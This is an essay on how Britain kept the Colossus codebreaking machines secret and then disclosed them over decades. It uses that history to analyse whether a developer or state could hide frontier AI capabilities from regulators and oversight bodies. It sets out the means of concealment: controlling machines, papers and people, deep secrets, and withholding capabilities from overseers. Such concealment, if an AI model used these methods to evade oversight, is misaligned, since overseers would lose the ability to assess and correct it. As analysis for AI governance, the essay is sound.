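# The secrecy and dismantling of Colossus as a precedent for hiding frontier AI capabilities from oversight bodies

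## Colossus, frontier AI and the argument from precedent

Colossus was a set of electronic machines that the British Post Office built during the Second World War to help break a German teleprinter cipher. The first began operating in February 1944 at Bletchley Park, the government's codebreaking centre, and ten were running when the war in Europe ended. The government dismantled most of them after 1945 and did not admit they had existed until 1975.

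Colossus was a large secret kept for a long time, which makes it a natural comparison when asking whether a company or a state could build a powerful AI system and hide it from the bodies meant to oversee it. The strength of the comparison depends a lot on details, starting with what Colossus did and how many people that required.

### The Tunny cipher

From 1941 the German army sent more and more of its highest-level messages by radio teleprinter. An operator typed plain German at a keyboard, a cipher attachment from the Lorenz company scrambled each letter on its way to the transmitter, and a matching attachment at the far end turned the signal back into German. The British called the cipher, and its traffic, Tunny. Hitler and the High Command used it to reach the commanders of army groups. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in *Colossus*, prints a translation of one message from April 1943,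 in which Army Group South set out its view of the Soviet forces around Kursk more than two months before the German attack there. (The codebreakers read that one months before any Colossus existed.)

A teleprinter sends every character as five signals, each a pulse or a gap. Bletchley Park wrote a pulse as a cross and a gap as a dot, so M is ••xxx and N is ••xx•. The Tunny machine generated a long run of characters, called the key stream, and added one key character to each message character. It added them signal by signal, with two matching signals making a dot and two different ones making a cross. M plus N is therefore ••••x, which is T. Adding N to T gives M again, so the receiving machine recovered the message by generating the same key and adding it to the encrypted text. In Copeland's worked example, the message COLOSSUS and the key WZHI/NR9 produce the encrypted text XDIVSDFE. The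 stroke and the 9 in the key stand for non-letter signals.

Twelve wheels produced the key. Each had small cams around its rim that the operator could switch on or off, and as the wheel turned, the cams gave a repeating pattern of crosses and dots.

| Group | Positions on each wheel | How the wheels move |
|---|---|---|
| Five chi wheels | 41, 31, 29, 26, 23 | One step after every letter |
| Five psi wheels | 43, 47, 51, 53, 59 | All together, or not at all |
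| Two motor wheels | 61, 37 | They control whether the psi wheels move |

At any moment the chi wheels supplied one character, the psi wheels supplied another, and their sum was the key. To read a message, a codebreaker needed the pattern of cams on every wheel and the position from which each wheel had started. The Germans changed the motor patterns daily. At first they kept the same chi and psi patterns for a month or more, but from August 1944 they changed those daily too. The starting positions were new for every message. Bletchley Park called finding the patterns "wheel breaking" and finding the starting positions "wheel setting", and the Post Office built Colossus for wheel setting.

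### Finding a start position by counting

The five chi wheels can start in 41 × 31 × 29 × 26 × 23 = 22,041,682 ways, far too many to try on every message. In November 1942 Bill Tutte, a member of Bletchley Park's research section, found a way to test the first two chi wheels while ignoring the other three, which leaves 41 × 31 = 1,271 combinations.

The method uses changes in the signals. It adds together the first two of the five rows of signals in the intercepted message, then replaces each mark in the result with a dot if it matches the one before it and a cross if it differs. The mathematician Alan Turing had introduced this second step, called differencing, a few months earlier. The method applies the same two steps to the output of the first two chi wheels from a trial starting position, then counts the places where the two resulting rows agree.

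The message row and the chi row agree about half the time from a wrong start and slightly more often from the right one. At the right start, the chi contribution cancels out, leaving the German text plus the psi wheels, neither of which is random. The psi wheels often stand still, which produces no change, so about 70 per cent of the differenced psi marks are dots, according to Copeland's account of Tutte's figures. The differenced German is about 60 per cent dots, partly because operators habitually repeated certain characters. The rows agree wherever the psi mark and the German mark are the same. If the two are independent, that happens 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54 of the time, which Copeland rounds to about 55 per cent.

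With an advantage of four or five percentage points, the right start on a message of 10,000 letters scores around 5,400, while a wrong one scores about 5,000, give or take 50, so the right one is easy to identify. On 1,000 letters the scores are 540 and 500, give or take 16, and in 1,271 attempts several wrong starts will do as well as the right one by luck. Short messages therefore often could not be broken. *Breaking Teleprinter Ciphers at Bletchley Park* (Good, Michie and Timms, 2015), the published version of the codebreakers' own 1945 report, puts the rough minimum at 1,200 to 6,200 letters, depending on the wheel patterns in use. Once the first two wheels were in place, similar counts fixed the other three, singly or in pairs.

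The arithmetic is simple, but there is an enormous amount of it. Max Newman, the Cambridge mathematician who ran the section that attacked Tunny by machine, estimated that a single long message might take several hundred years by hand. Colossus, designed by the Post Office engineer Tommy Flowers, read the message from a loop of paper tape at 5,000 letters a second and generated the wheel patterns electronically. A 5,000-letter message took one second per pass, so 1,271 passes took about 21 minutes. Later machines used five counters to try five starting positions at once, which cut the time to a little over four minutes. Even at that speed, trying all 22 million combinations would have taken about 51 days.

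The final output was five numbers, shown in a diagram by Haigh (2019) as 31, 3, 25, 18 and 5 for a sample message. Another machine then stripped the chi contribution from the text, and codebreakers in a separate section used their knowledge of German to work out the psi and motor wheels by hand. By the end of 1944 there were enough Colossi to set all twelve wheels on a large proportion of messages, and a few machines had switched to wheel breaking.

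### The size of the operation

Ten Colossi were working in May 1945, and engineers had just started to assemble an eleventh when the work stopped. The first Colossus contained about 1,600 valves (vacuum tubes used as electronic switches), and each of the improved Mark 2 machines contained about 2,400. Together, the ten working machines had well over 20,000.

Newman's section eventually grew to 272 Wrens (members of the Women's Royal Naval Service, who operated the machines) and 27 men, according to Good and colleagues. A staff table for April 1945 from the same 1945 report, which the engineer Tony Sale put online as *The Newmanry History* (1945) at Codes and Ciphers, lists 325 people, including 273 Wrens and 28 engineers. The first count probably leaves out the engineers. Two years earlier, the section had 18 people.

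Those figures cover only one section. More than 800 people worked at Knockholt in Kent, the listening station that intercepted the traffic, according to *The titans who won key battle*, a book review in Times Higher Education. From November 1942 they took down almost 168,000 transmissions, from which the codebreakers produced 13,500 decrypts, roughly one for every twelve. More than 70 per cent of the decrypts date from after June 1944, when at least three Colossi were in service.

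Colossus was not used against Enigma, and Turing did not design it, though popular accounts tend to get both points wrong. Codebreakers attacked Enigma, the better-known German cipher machine, whose output was sent in Morse code, with electromechanical machines called bombes, which Turing did design. *Contextualizing Colossus* (Haigh and Priestley, 2020) gives Turing little part in Colossus, although Copeland points out that the whole machine attack rested on Turing's idea of differencing.

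Colossus was also not a stored-program computer, one that holds its instructions in memory and changes task when someone loads new ones. Operators set up a Colossus run with switches and plugs. The first stored-program computer ran in Manchester in June 1948. Copeland still calls Colossus the first large-scale electronic computer. Haigh and Priestley (2018), in *Colossus and Programmability*, think it was neither programmable nor a computer, because it did no mathematics beyond counting and its users could not fundamentally change the sequence of operations. The disagreement bears somewhat on how big the secret was, since a very fast special-purpose counter is a smaller secret than a general computer. On either view, the first comparable American machine, ENIAC, came about two years later.

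### Frontier models and the bodies that oversee them

The AI models behind today's chatbots and software agents consist mostly of numbers, called weights, with a fairly short program for using them. The weights start out more or less arbitrary. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve its outputs. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The finished weights are stored in a set of files. Anyone who has the files, the program and enough chips can run the model, and a copy works exactly as well as the original.

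A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time, and it can be unremarkable a year later. Capability here means what a system can do when competent people run it with adequate resources. Colossus illustrates why the definition includes the people and resources. On the machine that preceded it, a single letter missing from a tape spoiled the run, and Newman's staff spent about half their operating time on checks. A Colossus without clean tapes, known wheel patterns and trained Wrens would have set very few messages. Similarly, an AI model may do much more with good tools, plenty of computing time and skilled users than it does in a quick trial, and even its developer may not know how much more.

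An unreleased model is one that its developer has trained, and may be using internally, but has not offered to the public. This is normal in itself, since every model is unreleased between the end of training and its launch, and some never launch because they cost too much to run or a better one comes along. Concealment is narrower and means knowingly keeping a fact from someone entitled to it, whether by staying silent, making a false statement or destroying the evidence.

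Oversight bodies are the regulators, legislatures, courts, inspectorates and official AI testing institutes that have a right or an agreed role to examine what a developer or a government agency does. Their powers differ considerably. A court can order a company to hand over documents, while a testing institute that works by voluntary agreement may see only what the developer chooses to show it. The public, journalists and rival companies are not oversight bodies, even though they may want the same information.

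### The argument

With those terms in place, the argument from precedent fits into four lines:

1. Britain hid a decisive computing capability for thirty years.
2. It did so by controlling machines, papers and people.
3. An AI developer or a state controls the same three things.
4. So a developer or a state could hide an AI capability from its overseers for a long time.

The thirty years in the first premise run from the end of the war. Randell (1980), the computer scientist whose inquiries brought Colossus to public notice, counts thirty-two years of official silence, ending with the release of photographs in October 1975. The word "decisive" in the premise depends on how valuable the traffic was. Copeland holds that Tunny decrypts changed the course of the war in Europe, and most of those decrypts came after the Colossi arrived.

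*The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus*, a BBC article by Ward (2013), outlines the events behind the second premise: workers broke up the machines, the design documents were burned, and the Official Secrets Act bound the staff, who had already worked in compartments and seldom knew what colleagues in the next room were doing. The premise also requires that these measures were the reason the secret held.

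The third premise extends the argument to AI by matching parts of the Colossus project to parts of an AI project. The machines correspond to chips and the data centres that house them, and the papers to code, test results and internal reports. The people correspond to employees under confidentiality agreements or, in a government project, security clearances. Weights are harder to place. They are partly like the machines, because they do the work, and partly like the blueprints, because anyone who has them can make another copy.

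The conclusion, in the last line, is only that this is possible. A reader can accept it without believing that any developer is hiding a model now, or that most developers who tried would succeed. It also doesn't define "a long time". Thirty years is far too long a standard for frontier AI, because this year's frontier model may be ordinary by next year. A model hidden for only a few months could be hidden for the entire time it was the most capable in the world.

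## How Britain kept Colossus secret

The Colossi were still running when Sir Edward Travis, the head of Bletchley Park, issued a special order on secrecy on 7 May 1945, the day German commanders signed the surrender at Reims. *Policing the Past* (Aldrich, 2004) traces two reasons for silence to that order and to an office note from ten days earlier. One was that Britain would want to use the same methods against future enemies. The other was that if the Germans learned that the Allies had been reading Hitler's messages, they might say they were "not well and fairly beaten". After the First World War, many Germans had believed that traitors at home had cost them victory, and early fascist parties had exploited that belief.

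The secrecy rule covered all of Ultra, the wartime label for intelligence from broken enemy ciphers, which official papers called "special intelligence". Colossus was a small part of that secret, and it stayed hidden for the next thirty years mostly because of a policy on codebreaking in general.

### Managing the history of the war

In the summer of 1944, Victor Cavendish-Bentinck had begun to worry that historians might work out that someone had been reading the Axis powers' ciphers. He chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), where British departments discussed high-level intelligence. Officials could burn British records or lock them up, but German, Italian and Japanese records were getting out as the Axis retreated, and historians could compare them with Allied decisions.

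By July 1945 a committee of the London Signals Intelligence Board, the senior British authority on intercepted messages, had decided that locking away records would not be enough to keep the codebreaking secret. It expected the public to want a detailed history of the war soon, and thought the government should supply one that omitted the codebreaking. On 31 July the Joint Intelligence Committee warned the Chiefs of Staff that the existence of intelligence from codebreaking should "NEVER be disclosed".

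Officials told official historians about Ultra so that they could write around it, because a historian who didn't know the secret might come across it by accident and publish it. Each historian signed a document promising to keep Ultra out of the book, and other officials checked the draft. Ministers, generals and diplomats who had known the secret had to leave it out of their memoirs, and officials screened some of those too.

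By November 1947 the Naval Intelligence Department was screening several official naval histories. In February 1948 the Joint Intelligence Committee sent a directive to the chief historians, and in March New Zealand's signals intelligence committee assured London that it was following the same policy. Aldrich calls the official history programme the last deception operation of the war. That seems fair, because readers got long, careful books and most had no reason to suspect that they left out anything so large.

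Winston Churchill was harder to manage. He left Ultra out of his history of the war without being reminded, but he wanted to print his telegrams to Stalin, Roosevelt and Truman word for word. GCHQ (Government Communications Headquarters, the new name for the Bletchley Park organisation) feared that Soviet codebreakers could match a printed telegram to the enciphered version they had intercepted. A known text of this kind, called a crib, might have helped them read other messages in the same cipher. Sir Stewart Menzies, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, raised this with Churchill over dinner on 9 June 1948. Churchill was unimpressed but agreed to paraphrase the telegrams.

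Officials screened books for decades. In 1968 they made Donald McLachlan remove every mention of Ultra from *Room 39*, his book on naval intelligence, which went on sale with asterisks marking the cuts. Yet the people running the screening had never expected it to last. In 1946 a public American inquiry into Pearl Harbor revealed that the United States had broken Japanese diplomatic codes, and British officials waited for someone to ask about the German ones. In 1967 a book in Polish discussed the breaking of Enigma, but few people noticed.

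The secrecy restricted engineers as well as historians. In September 1945 Tommy Flowers, who had designed Colossus, and a colleague, Bill Chandler, left for a six-week tour of American computing laboratories. They saw ENIAC and met its designers, Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, but could not mention that ten large electronic machines had already been running in England. Years later, an American lawsuit over the ENIAC patents produced a huge amount of testimony about who had invented what. In *The COLOSSUS*, Randell (1980) wrote that, as far as he could determine, none of it mentioned Colossus or Bletchley Park.

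### What happened to the machines

Colossus had little use after the war because its circuits matched the wheels of one German cipher machine. Work on old Tunny messages ended on 8 July 1945. Max Newman, who ran the section that used the Colossi, had already sent Travis a plan for the equipment on 3 June. He wanted to keep two complete Colossi for further research and save the tape readers and counters from the rest for the new computing groups. The other racks would go back to the Post Office research station at Dollis Hill, in north-west London, where engineers would dismantle them. Travis accepted most of the plan.

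The two surviving machines went to GCHQ's new site at Eastcote, on the edge of London, in April 1946, and moved with the agency to Cheltenham between 1952 and 1954. GCHQ took one apart in 1959 and the other in 1960, according to a passage quoted on the Retrocomputing Forum.

Those last dates may be slightly early. The Record's *GCHQ celebrates 80th anniversary of world's first digital computer* quotes Bill Marshall, a former GCHQ engineer who remembers maintaining a Colossus for a year during the 1960s. He had a few circuit diagrams but no detailed handbook, and nobody explained what the machine was doing. GCHQ now says Colossus was last used in the early 1960s. Crypto Museum, a website about cipher machines, gives end dates of 1959 and 1960 for the two machines but also shows a GCHQ photograph captioned "Colossus in 1963". If the caption is right, at least one machine was still standing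 three years after the later of those dates. Around 1960 is a reasonable estimate, though the end may have been later.

Sources also disagree about which two machines GCHQ kept. The passage on the forum identifies them as Colossi 11 and 12, one of them nicknamed Colossus Blue. This is puzzling because only ten were working when the war in Europe ended, and an eleventh was unfinished. Tony Sale, the engineer who later led the rebuilding of a Colossus, wrote that workers dismantled eight of the ten at Bletchley Park and that the other two went to Eastcote. Sale's version fits Newman's plan better. GCHQ may have finished machines already on order, or someone may have numbered them differently, but no document supports either explanation.

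Accounts also differ on when the drawings were burned. Flowers remembered being ordered to destroy the records and putting the drawings and plans into a boiler fire. He later called the order "a terrible mistake". Ward says the burning happened when workers broke up the machines. Sale placed it in 1960, in a passage Bruderer quotes in *Turing, Churchill, and the Colossus*.

Both dates could be right. GCHQ's engineers needed diagrams for as long as they had machines to repair, so some must have survived any fire in the 1940s, and GCHQ may have burned its own set when the last Colossus was dismantled. There may instead have been only one fire, in which case one of the dates is wrong. Some records survived, including diagrams that Marshall still had in the 1960s and notes that some of the original engineers had quietly kept at home.

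### How the secret came out

Jack Good, a codebreaker who had worked in Newman's section, gave the first hint of Colossus in print in a 1970 paper on the social effects of computers. The paper listed successive generations of machines, and one entry described a British codebreaking machine, dated 1943, that was electronic and still classified. The entry named Newman, Good, Flowers and another codebreaker, Donald Michie, but did not use the word Colossus.

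By then, officials were thinking about releasing information on early wartime computers. The National Archives' *Colossus computer* lists a Cabinet Office file on the subject that covers July 1970 to March 1976. It is unclear whether Good's paper had anything to do with the file.

*A Turing Enigma* (Randell, 2012) describes how Randell came across the secret almost by accident. In about 1971 he was collecting historical papers on the origins of computers, and a colleague asked why Alan Turing was missing. Turing's mother had written a biography of him, but she knew nothing about his war work except where he had done it. Randell began writing to people who might know more.

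The first replies to Randell were guarded. Michie wrote that Turing had been familiar during the war with electronic computers that came years before ENIAC. Flowers wrote that the machines "were top secret and have never been declassified", and then described in general terms how they worked. Randell combined the answers in a confidential draft and sent it to everyone quoted in it. In response, Michie sent a much fuller letter that gave the name Colossus, the tape speeds, the engineers' names and an estimate that about ten machines had been installed. Randell published these findings in 1972, with the agreement of those who had supplied them.

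Randell also asked the prime minister, Edward Heath, to declassify the project. According to Ward, Heath refused on the ground that the wartime operation "still has important current implications". For some time, the written refusal was the only unclassified official document Randell knew of that in effect admitted that Britain had built an electronic computer during the war. Heath also promised a detailed history, which would stay classified. Don Horwood, one of the Colossus engineers, completed it in August 1973.

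(The order of events is a little uncertain. Randell dates the refusal to January 1972 and tells of it after the letter from Flowers, but that letter carries the date 15 February 1972.)

In the spring of 1974 the government relaxed its ban on mentioning Ultra, and Frederick Winterbotham, who had helped to distribute the intelligence during the war, published *The Ultra Secret*. It was one of several books by insiders that gradually weakened the secrecy policy. Winterbotham told a huge audience that Britain had read Germany's ciphers, but he mentioned computing only in a few lines about a bronze-coloured machine he had seen in early 1940. This was almost certainly a bombe, the machine used against Enigma, because Colossus did not exist for another three years.

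Randell tried again that November. He had been strongly advised not to write to the prime minister, because the earlier letter had caused trouble on both sides of the Atlantic, so he wrote to Sir Leonard Hooper, a former head of GCHQ then at the Cabinet Office. In May 1975 Hooper replied that the government would release some information about the equipment. On 2 July Randell went to the Cabinet Office, where Hooper and GCHQ's chief scientist, Ralph Benjamin, showed him wartime photographs of Colossus and went through the wording of the caption with him.

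The government also offered Randell interviews with the project's leaders. Officials would first tell the leaders what they could discuss, and would read Randell's paper before he published it. Official historians had worked under similar terms since the 1940s, but this time the government had agreed to disclose part of the secret.

The photographs went to the Public Record Office, the national archive, in October 1975. Randell gave the date as 20 October in his original paper and as 25 October in a 2012 lecture. 20 October looks more likely, because he recorded it within months of the event and 25 October was a Saturday.

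Officials worded the caption carefully. They began with Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of mechanical computers, and placed Colossus in the history of computing. They named the Foreign Office's "Department of Communications" as the machine's owner and listed technical features such as the number of valves and the reading speed. They left out the machine's purpose and what had happened to the machines after the war, and said only that "a considerable number" had followed the first.

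The caption was also misleading about Turing. According to it, his earlier work had "its full influence on the design concept". The engineers and codebreakers Randell interviewed did not support this, nor did the codebreakers' 1945 report, which was still secret. *Colossus Origins and Originators* quotes the report: "Colossus was entirely the idea of Mr. Flowers."

Randell sent his draft to Benjamin on 12 April 1976. The changes he got back were fairly small and mainly removed any explicit link between the machines and codebreaking. Randell could write only that Bletchley Park's work was still secret, and that recent books strongly suggested it had been cryptologic. He could keep his references to those books, so an attentive reader would have had little trouble making the connection. For a little over a year, the British public could read about the codebreaking and the computer in separate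 publications, while the government declined to connect them.

Randell presented the paper in June 1976 at a conference in Los Alamos, New Mexico, on the history of computing. Mauchly, who was in the audience, had believed until then that he had helped to invent the first electronic computer. The talk drew so many questions that the organisers added an evening session with Randell and Allen Coombs, who had taken over the Colossus project from Flowers.

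Williams (2018), in *The First Public Discussion of the Secret Colossus Project*, admits to taping that session with a microphone hidden in a briefcase. Randell would lean over during Coombs's technical explanations to remind him of the Official Secrets Act, but Coombs sometimes carried on anyway. They did refuse some questions, according to the transcript, *Evening Session on COLOSSUS* (Coombs and Randell, 2017). When someone asked how the machines had affected the war, Coombs said he couldn't discuss it and told the audience to buy Winterbotham's book. Randell answered "No" to a question about the nature of the problem and the number of permutations, then went on to the next topic.

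That restriction lasted less than a year. Early in 1977 the BBC series *The Secret War* explained that Colossus had helped break high-level German teleprinter messages. The programme showed the wrong cipher machine, one made by Siemens, and the Lorenz attachment became known as the real target only several years later.

The detailed methods stayed secret much longer. An official history of British wartime intelligence began to appear in 1979, but its planners had wanted it to cover what intelligence had achieved, with little on how it was done. The government did not release the *General Report on Tunny*, in which the codebreakers had set out their methods in full in 1945, until 2000. GCHQ published more photographs and documents in January 2024, for the eightieth anniversary of Colossus, but much of the material on Colossus in the National Archives remained classified, according to The Record.

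### Official reasons and later guesses

The Record also describes the reasons for the secrecy as unknown. For Ultra as a whole that is wrong, because the 1945 papers give them. Officials still raised the worry about German excuses in 1958, when they briefed the historian Michael Howard on Ultra before he began work on an official history. By 1969 GCHQ was also concerned that a detailed history might mention people who had stayed on after 1945, and so draw attention to the agency's continued existence in peacetime.

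The need to protect methods is the most convincing explanation for the secrecy around Colossus, at least until the early 1960s, because GCHQ was still using the machines. Heath's reference to current implications suggests that officials still saw something to protect in 1972, though he didn't say what it was.

A popular theory holds that Britain kept exporting Lorenz cipher machines until the 1960s without telling the buyers that it could read their messages. The Record presents this as speculation and offers no document in support. The fact that Britain kept two Colossus machines for fifteen years is weak evidence for the theory. Colossus was built around the Lorenz wheels, so keeping the machines would make sense if someone was still using that cipher. But Newman had asked for them as research specimens, and Horwood's classified history records several attempts, with mixed success, to adapt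 them to more general work.

A similar claim about Enigma has somewhat better support. Aldrich cites a 2002 talk by David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, who said that some governments, especially in Africa, kept using old Enigma machines after the war while Britain and the United States read their messages. By the 1970s those machines were wearing out, so the secret was losing its value at about the time officials relaxed the secrecy. But this is one historian's account at a conference, and it concerns a different cipher from the one Colossus was used to break.

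### What popular accounts get wrong

According to many accounts, Churchill personally ordered the destruction of every Colossus. Bruderer calls this "evidently false" and quotes Sale on the two machines that survived, but their survival proves only that not every machine was destroyed. The letters from the summer of 1945 are better evidence, because they show that the decision was made at a much lower level. Newman proposed what to keep and Travis approved it, which would be hard to reconcile with a personal order from the prime minister. Carpenter (2024), in *Colossus at 80*, a discussion among historians of computing, asked when the Churchill story had first circulated, but its origin remains unclear.

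Accounts of the dismantling often say that workers broke the machines into pieces no bigger than a man's hand. The phrase seems to have no wartime source, and it conflicts with Newman's plan. He wanted the counters kept whole and pointed out that they had little value as scrap. The phrase may be a garbled memory of how the machines were built. To keep the secret from the Post Office workers who assembled Colossus, the wiring was divided into separate panels, each so small that the workers could not tell what the circuits were for, as Randell learned from the engineers.

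Thirty years is more accurate, but it applies only to the government's first public admission. Other parts of the secret came out earlier or much later.

| What became public | Year | Years after May 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain had built a classified electronic codebreaking machine | 1970 | 25 |
| The name Colossus and a rough description | 1972 | 27 |
| Official confirmation, with photographs | 1975 | 30 |
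| Its use against German teleprinter messages | 1977 | 32 |
| The codebreakers' full account of their methods | 2000 | 55 |

GCHQ added to the confusion in 2024 when its anniversary press release stated that the existence of Colossus "was only revealed in the early 2000s after six decades of secrecy". Silicon UK's *GCHQ Releases Unseen Photos Of WW2 Colossus Computer* repeated the claim, and Forces News ran a version of it. The claim is wrong, since the government had put photographs of the machine in a public archive in 1975. When a historian raised the point on a mailing list that day, Randell (2024), in *Colossus at 80*, replied with the dates of his own publications and of the official disclosure.

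The press office probably confused the disclosure of the machine's existence with the release of the technical records. Other writers have also failed to distinguish the two. Computer Weekly's *One man’s mission to uncover a WWII decryption machine*, for example, gives 2003 as the year of declassification, although it also describes the photographs released and the paper cleared for publication in the 1970s.

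## What is hidden, and from whom

People date the end of the Colossus secret anywhere from 1970 to 2000 because several facts about Colossus were secret and they came out at different times. The owners of a machine or an AI model can hide four things from outsiders: that it exists, what it can do, what they use it for, and how it works. Learning any of the last three reveals the first, but those three can come out in any order.

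It also matters whom the secret is kept from. A government may hide a codebreaking machine from an enemy, an ally, its own public, or a body that oversees the people running it. Colossus is a direct precedent for a developer or a state hiding AI capabilities from overseers only if it was hidden from an overseer too.

### Deep and shallow secrets

The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced the term "deep secret" in a 1988 book on secrets in private law. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her work but doesn't know what was said, the secret is shallow, and she can press her boss about it. If she doesn't know there was a meeting, the secret is deep, and she wouldn't think to ask.

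The legal scholar David Pozen (2010) applied the idea to governments in *Deep Secrecy*. It fits less neatly there because many officials and citizens have an interest in a state secret, which can be deep to some of them and shallow to others. Pozen therefore treats depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know there is a secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and when they find out.

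To show why it matters what sort of people know a secret, Pozen imagines a CIA plan to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If only intelligence officers and a few White House officials know, the plan will probably stay secret, because the officers share the same training and outlook. If a handful of Justice Department lawyers learn of it, they will probably object, since their job is to enforce the law, and they may take their objections to other officials.

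Many people knew about Colossus, but most of them were in similar positions. More than 300 worked in Newman's section in 1945, and others had built the machines or handled the results. They worked for the codebreaking organisation or its suppliers, the same secrecy law bound them all, and few had a job that gave them a reason to object to what they knew.

A secret can be closely guarded and still be shallow, meaning that outsiders know something is being withheld. GCHQ kept the codebreakers' methods secret longer than almost anything else about Colossus, but from 1975 anyone who saw the photographs of the machine could tell that the government was holding something back.

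Brian Randell's inquiries show how a deep secret becomes a shallow one. He could not ask the prime minister about a wartime electronic computer until veterans had hinted at one, and the refusal then confirmed that the government was withholding something. People who file freedom-of-information requests in the United States face the same obstacle. Unredacted (2010), a blog about government records, pointed out that it is hard to request a document without knowing that it exists.

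How deep a secret looks also depends on how broadly one describes it, which Pozen calls the problem of specification. A well-read person in 1950 could have guessed that Britain had employed codebreakers during the war, especially after the Pearl Harbor inquiry revealed that the Americans had broken Japanese codes. Britain's reading of Hitler's messages to his army groups was a much deeper secret, and so was the electronic machine that had helped its codebreakers do it.

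The historian Herbert Butterfield warned in 1951 that governments give historians the key to every drawer but one, and encourage them to believe that the last drawer holds nothing important. Aldrich reads this as a veiled comment on Ultra, which Butterfield probably knew about. The historian can see the locked drawer, so the secret is shallow by Scheppele's test. But a historian who believes the reassurance is no more likely to ask for the key than one who never saw the drawer.

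### "What" and "how"

In 1969, Burke Trend, the British Cabinet Secretary, wanted an official history of wartime intelligence, partly to repair the reputation of the secret services. Kim Philby, a Soviet agent who had worked inside the Secret Intelligence Service, had made them look incompetent in his memoirs the year before. Trend asked Dick White, a former head of that service, whether such a history was possible.

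The central distinction in White's report, according to Aldrich, was between a "what" history, which would tell readers what intelligence had contributed to the war, and a "how" history, which would also explain the sources and methods. Officials would not consider publishing a "how" history.

Officials and politicians disagreed about whether to publish even a "what" history, which would leave out the methods. The secret services suggested writing two books, a short one for the public and a fuller one that would stay secret. Trend proposed commissioning the "what" history and deciding whether to publish it once it was written, and the prime minister, Harold Wilson, agreed in July 1969. Edward Heath, then leader of the opposition, consulted two former prime ministers and reported "serious doubts", because none of the three could see how to leave the methods out.

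Their objection was sound. As early as July 1945, officials had noticed that the speed of Allied reactions would reveal the codebreaking, since no spy could have reported so fast. An honest account of what intelligence achieved would therefore reveal something about how it was achieved. White met Heath, by then prime minister, in February 1971, and the project went ahead. About a year later, Heath turned down Randell's request to declassify Colossus. The two decisions are consistent with White's distinction between what intelligence achieved and how, because a codebreaking machine is part of the how.

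The facts about Colossus came out in a different order from the one White had in mind. The photographs released in 1975 showed how the machine was built, but the official caption did not say what it was for. By 1983 Flowers had permission to publish an account of the first Colossus's hardware. The conditions, which Copeland quotes, allowed a technical description but no discussion of "the functions which they performed" or of the weaknesses in the German system that the codebreakers had exploited. A censor whose identity Flowers never learned then made him cut parts of his draft. Copeland compares writing under these restrictions to describing the inside of a radar receiver without mentioning that it locates aircraft.

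BBC viewers heard in 1977 what Colossus was for, so the restriction on disclosing its function was partly a formality after that. Official papers explaining the function became available only in 1996, from the American government, and the codebreakers' full report on their methods followed in 2000. Officials had released details of the hardware two decades before the papers on its function, probably because a foreign government could learn very little from 1940s valves by 1975, but might be able to adapt a statistical attack on one cipher machine for use against another.

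Colossus did essentially one job, so anyone who learned what it was used for also had a fair idea of what it could do. But a frontier AI model is general, so someone who knows that a company uses one to write software still can't tell whether it could break into a computer network. An overseer worried about danger mostly needs to know what the model can do, and may be willing to let the company keep much of how it works a trade secret.

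### Who knew about Colossus

Several groups outside Bletchley Park knew about the attack on Tunny by the end of the war, and some also knew about Colossus.

| Group | Britain was reading Tunny | Colossus existed |
|---|---|---|
| Churchill and the War Cabinet | Knew | Knew |
| American codebreakers | Knew | Knew, and knew what it was for |
| Soviet intelligence | Knew from 1943 | Unclear |
| German High Command | No sign that it knew | No sign that it knew |
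| Parliament as a body | Did not know | Did not know |
| The British public | Did not know | Did not know |

In the spring of 1944, Bletchley Park wanted many more Colossi than Flowers could make. Copeland writes that the War Cabinet gave Flowers his instructions and that Churchill gave him top priority for everything he needed. It is less clear what later ministers knew about the two machines that GCHQ kept, although Heath's refusal shows that the subject could still reach a prime minister in the 1970s.

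The Americans knew a good deal about Colossus, because their liaison officers at Bletchley Park sent Washington descriptions of what it did during the war. Jack Good used one of the surviving machines after the war. He wrote that the National Security Agency, GCHQ's American counterpart, dropped a plan for a new special-purpose machine after he showed that Colossus could do the work.

Britain and the United States had begun sharing signals intelligence before the United States entered the war. In *Never-Never Land and Wonderland*, Aldrich cites British committee minutes showing that in June 1941 Britain was telling its staff in the Far East to exchange information fully with American officials, including signals intelligence. But the knowledge stayed within a small part of the American government. The US Army had paid for ENIAC, but John Mauchly, who helped design it, did not hear about Colossus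 until the 1970s.

Telling an ally also gave that ally some control over when the secret came out. The papers the United States declassified in 1996 were copies of what American liaison officers had sent home, so the Americans disclosed the purpose of Colossus four years before Britain released the codebreakers' report. Aldrich had already described a similar pattern across the archives, in which the Americans released most of their wartime intelligence records after about forty years and the British released most of theirs after about fifty.

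The Soviet Union was an ally until 1945 and the main adversary soon afterwards. On 30 April 1943 Britain sent Stalin a report based on the Tunny message about Kursk, worded to hide its source. John Cairncross, a Soviet spy at Bletchley Park, was already smuggling raw Tunny decrypts to Moscow. Unlike the paraphrased report, which might have come from an agent in Berlin, the word-for-word decrypts showed that Britain had broken the cipher.

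Cairncross left Bletchley Park in June 1943, about eight months before the first Colossus began operating, so those decrypts were made without it. They still weaken one of the official reasons for keeping Ultra secret. The order of May 1945 was meant to protect methods that Britain might need against future enemies, but the Soviet Union, the most likely of these, had known for two years that Britain could read Tunny. In 1964 Cairncross privately admitted to British investigators that he had spied for the Soviet Union. From then on officials had good reason to suspect that Moscow knew more about Bletchley Park than the British public did, but they kept the ban on mentioning Ultra for another ten years.

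### Parliament and GCHQ

For most of the Colossus story, no outside body in Britain had a legal right to examine GCHQ. Ministers answered for the agency but long avoided saying what it did. According to a parliamentary question in Hansard (1984), the official record of debates, the government acknowledged in mid-1983 that GCHQ was an intelligence agency.

That acknowledgement came out of the scandal over Geoffrey Prime, who worked at GCHQ from 1968 to 1977 and had been selling secrets to the Soviet Union. A commission of judges and senior public servants investigated. The government published the commission's report in May 1983 but withheld the appendices, telling MPs that they contained classified information, according to Hansard (1983). The appendices were a shallow secret, because MPs knew that they existed and why they were withheld.

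Parliament first set up a permanent committee to scrutinise GCHQ through the *Intelligence Services Act 1994*, which came fully into force on 15 December that year. The Act openly describes GCHQ's work, including obtaining information from encrypted material, which is roughly what officials in 1945 had hoped never to disclose. Hansard (1993) records a minister telling the House of Lords that this was Parliament's first such opportunity since the services were founded. The committee would examine the spending, administration and policy of all three intelligence agencies.

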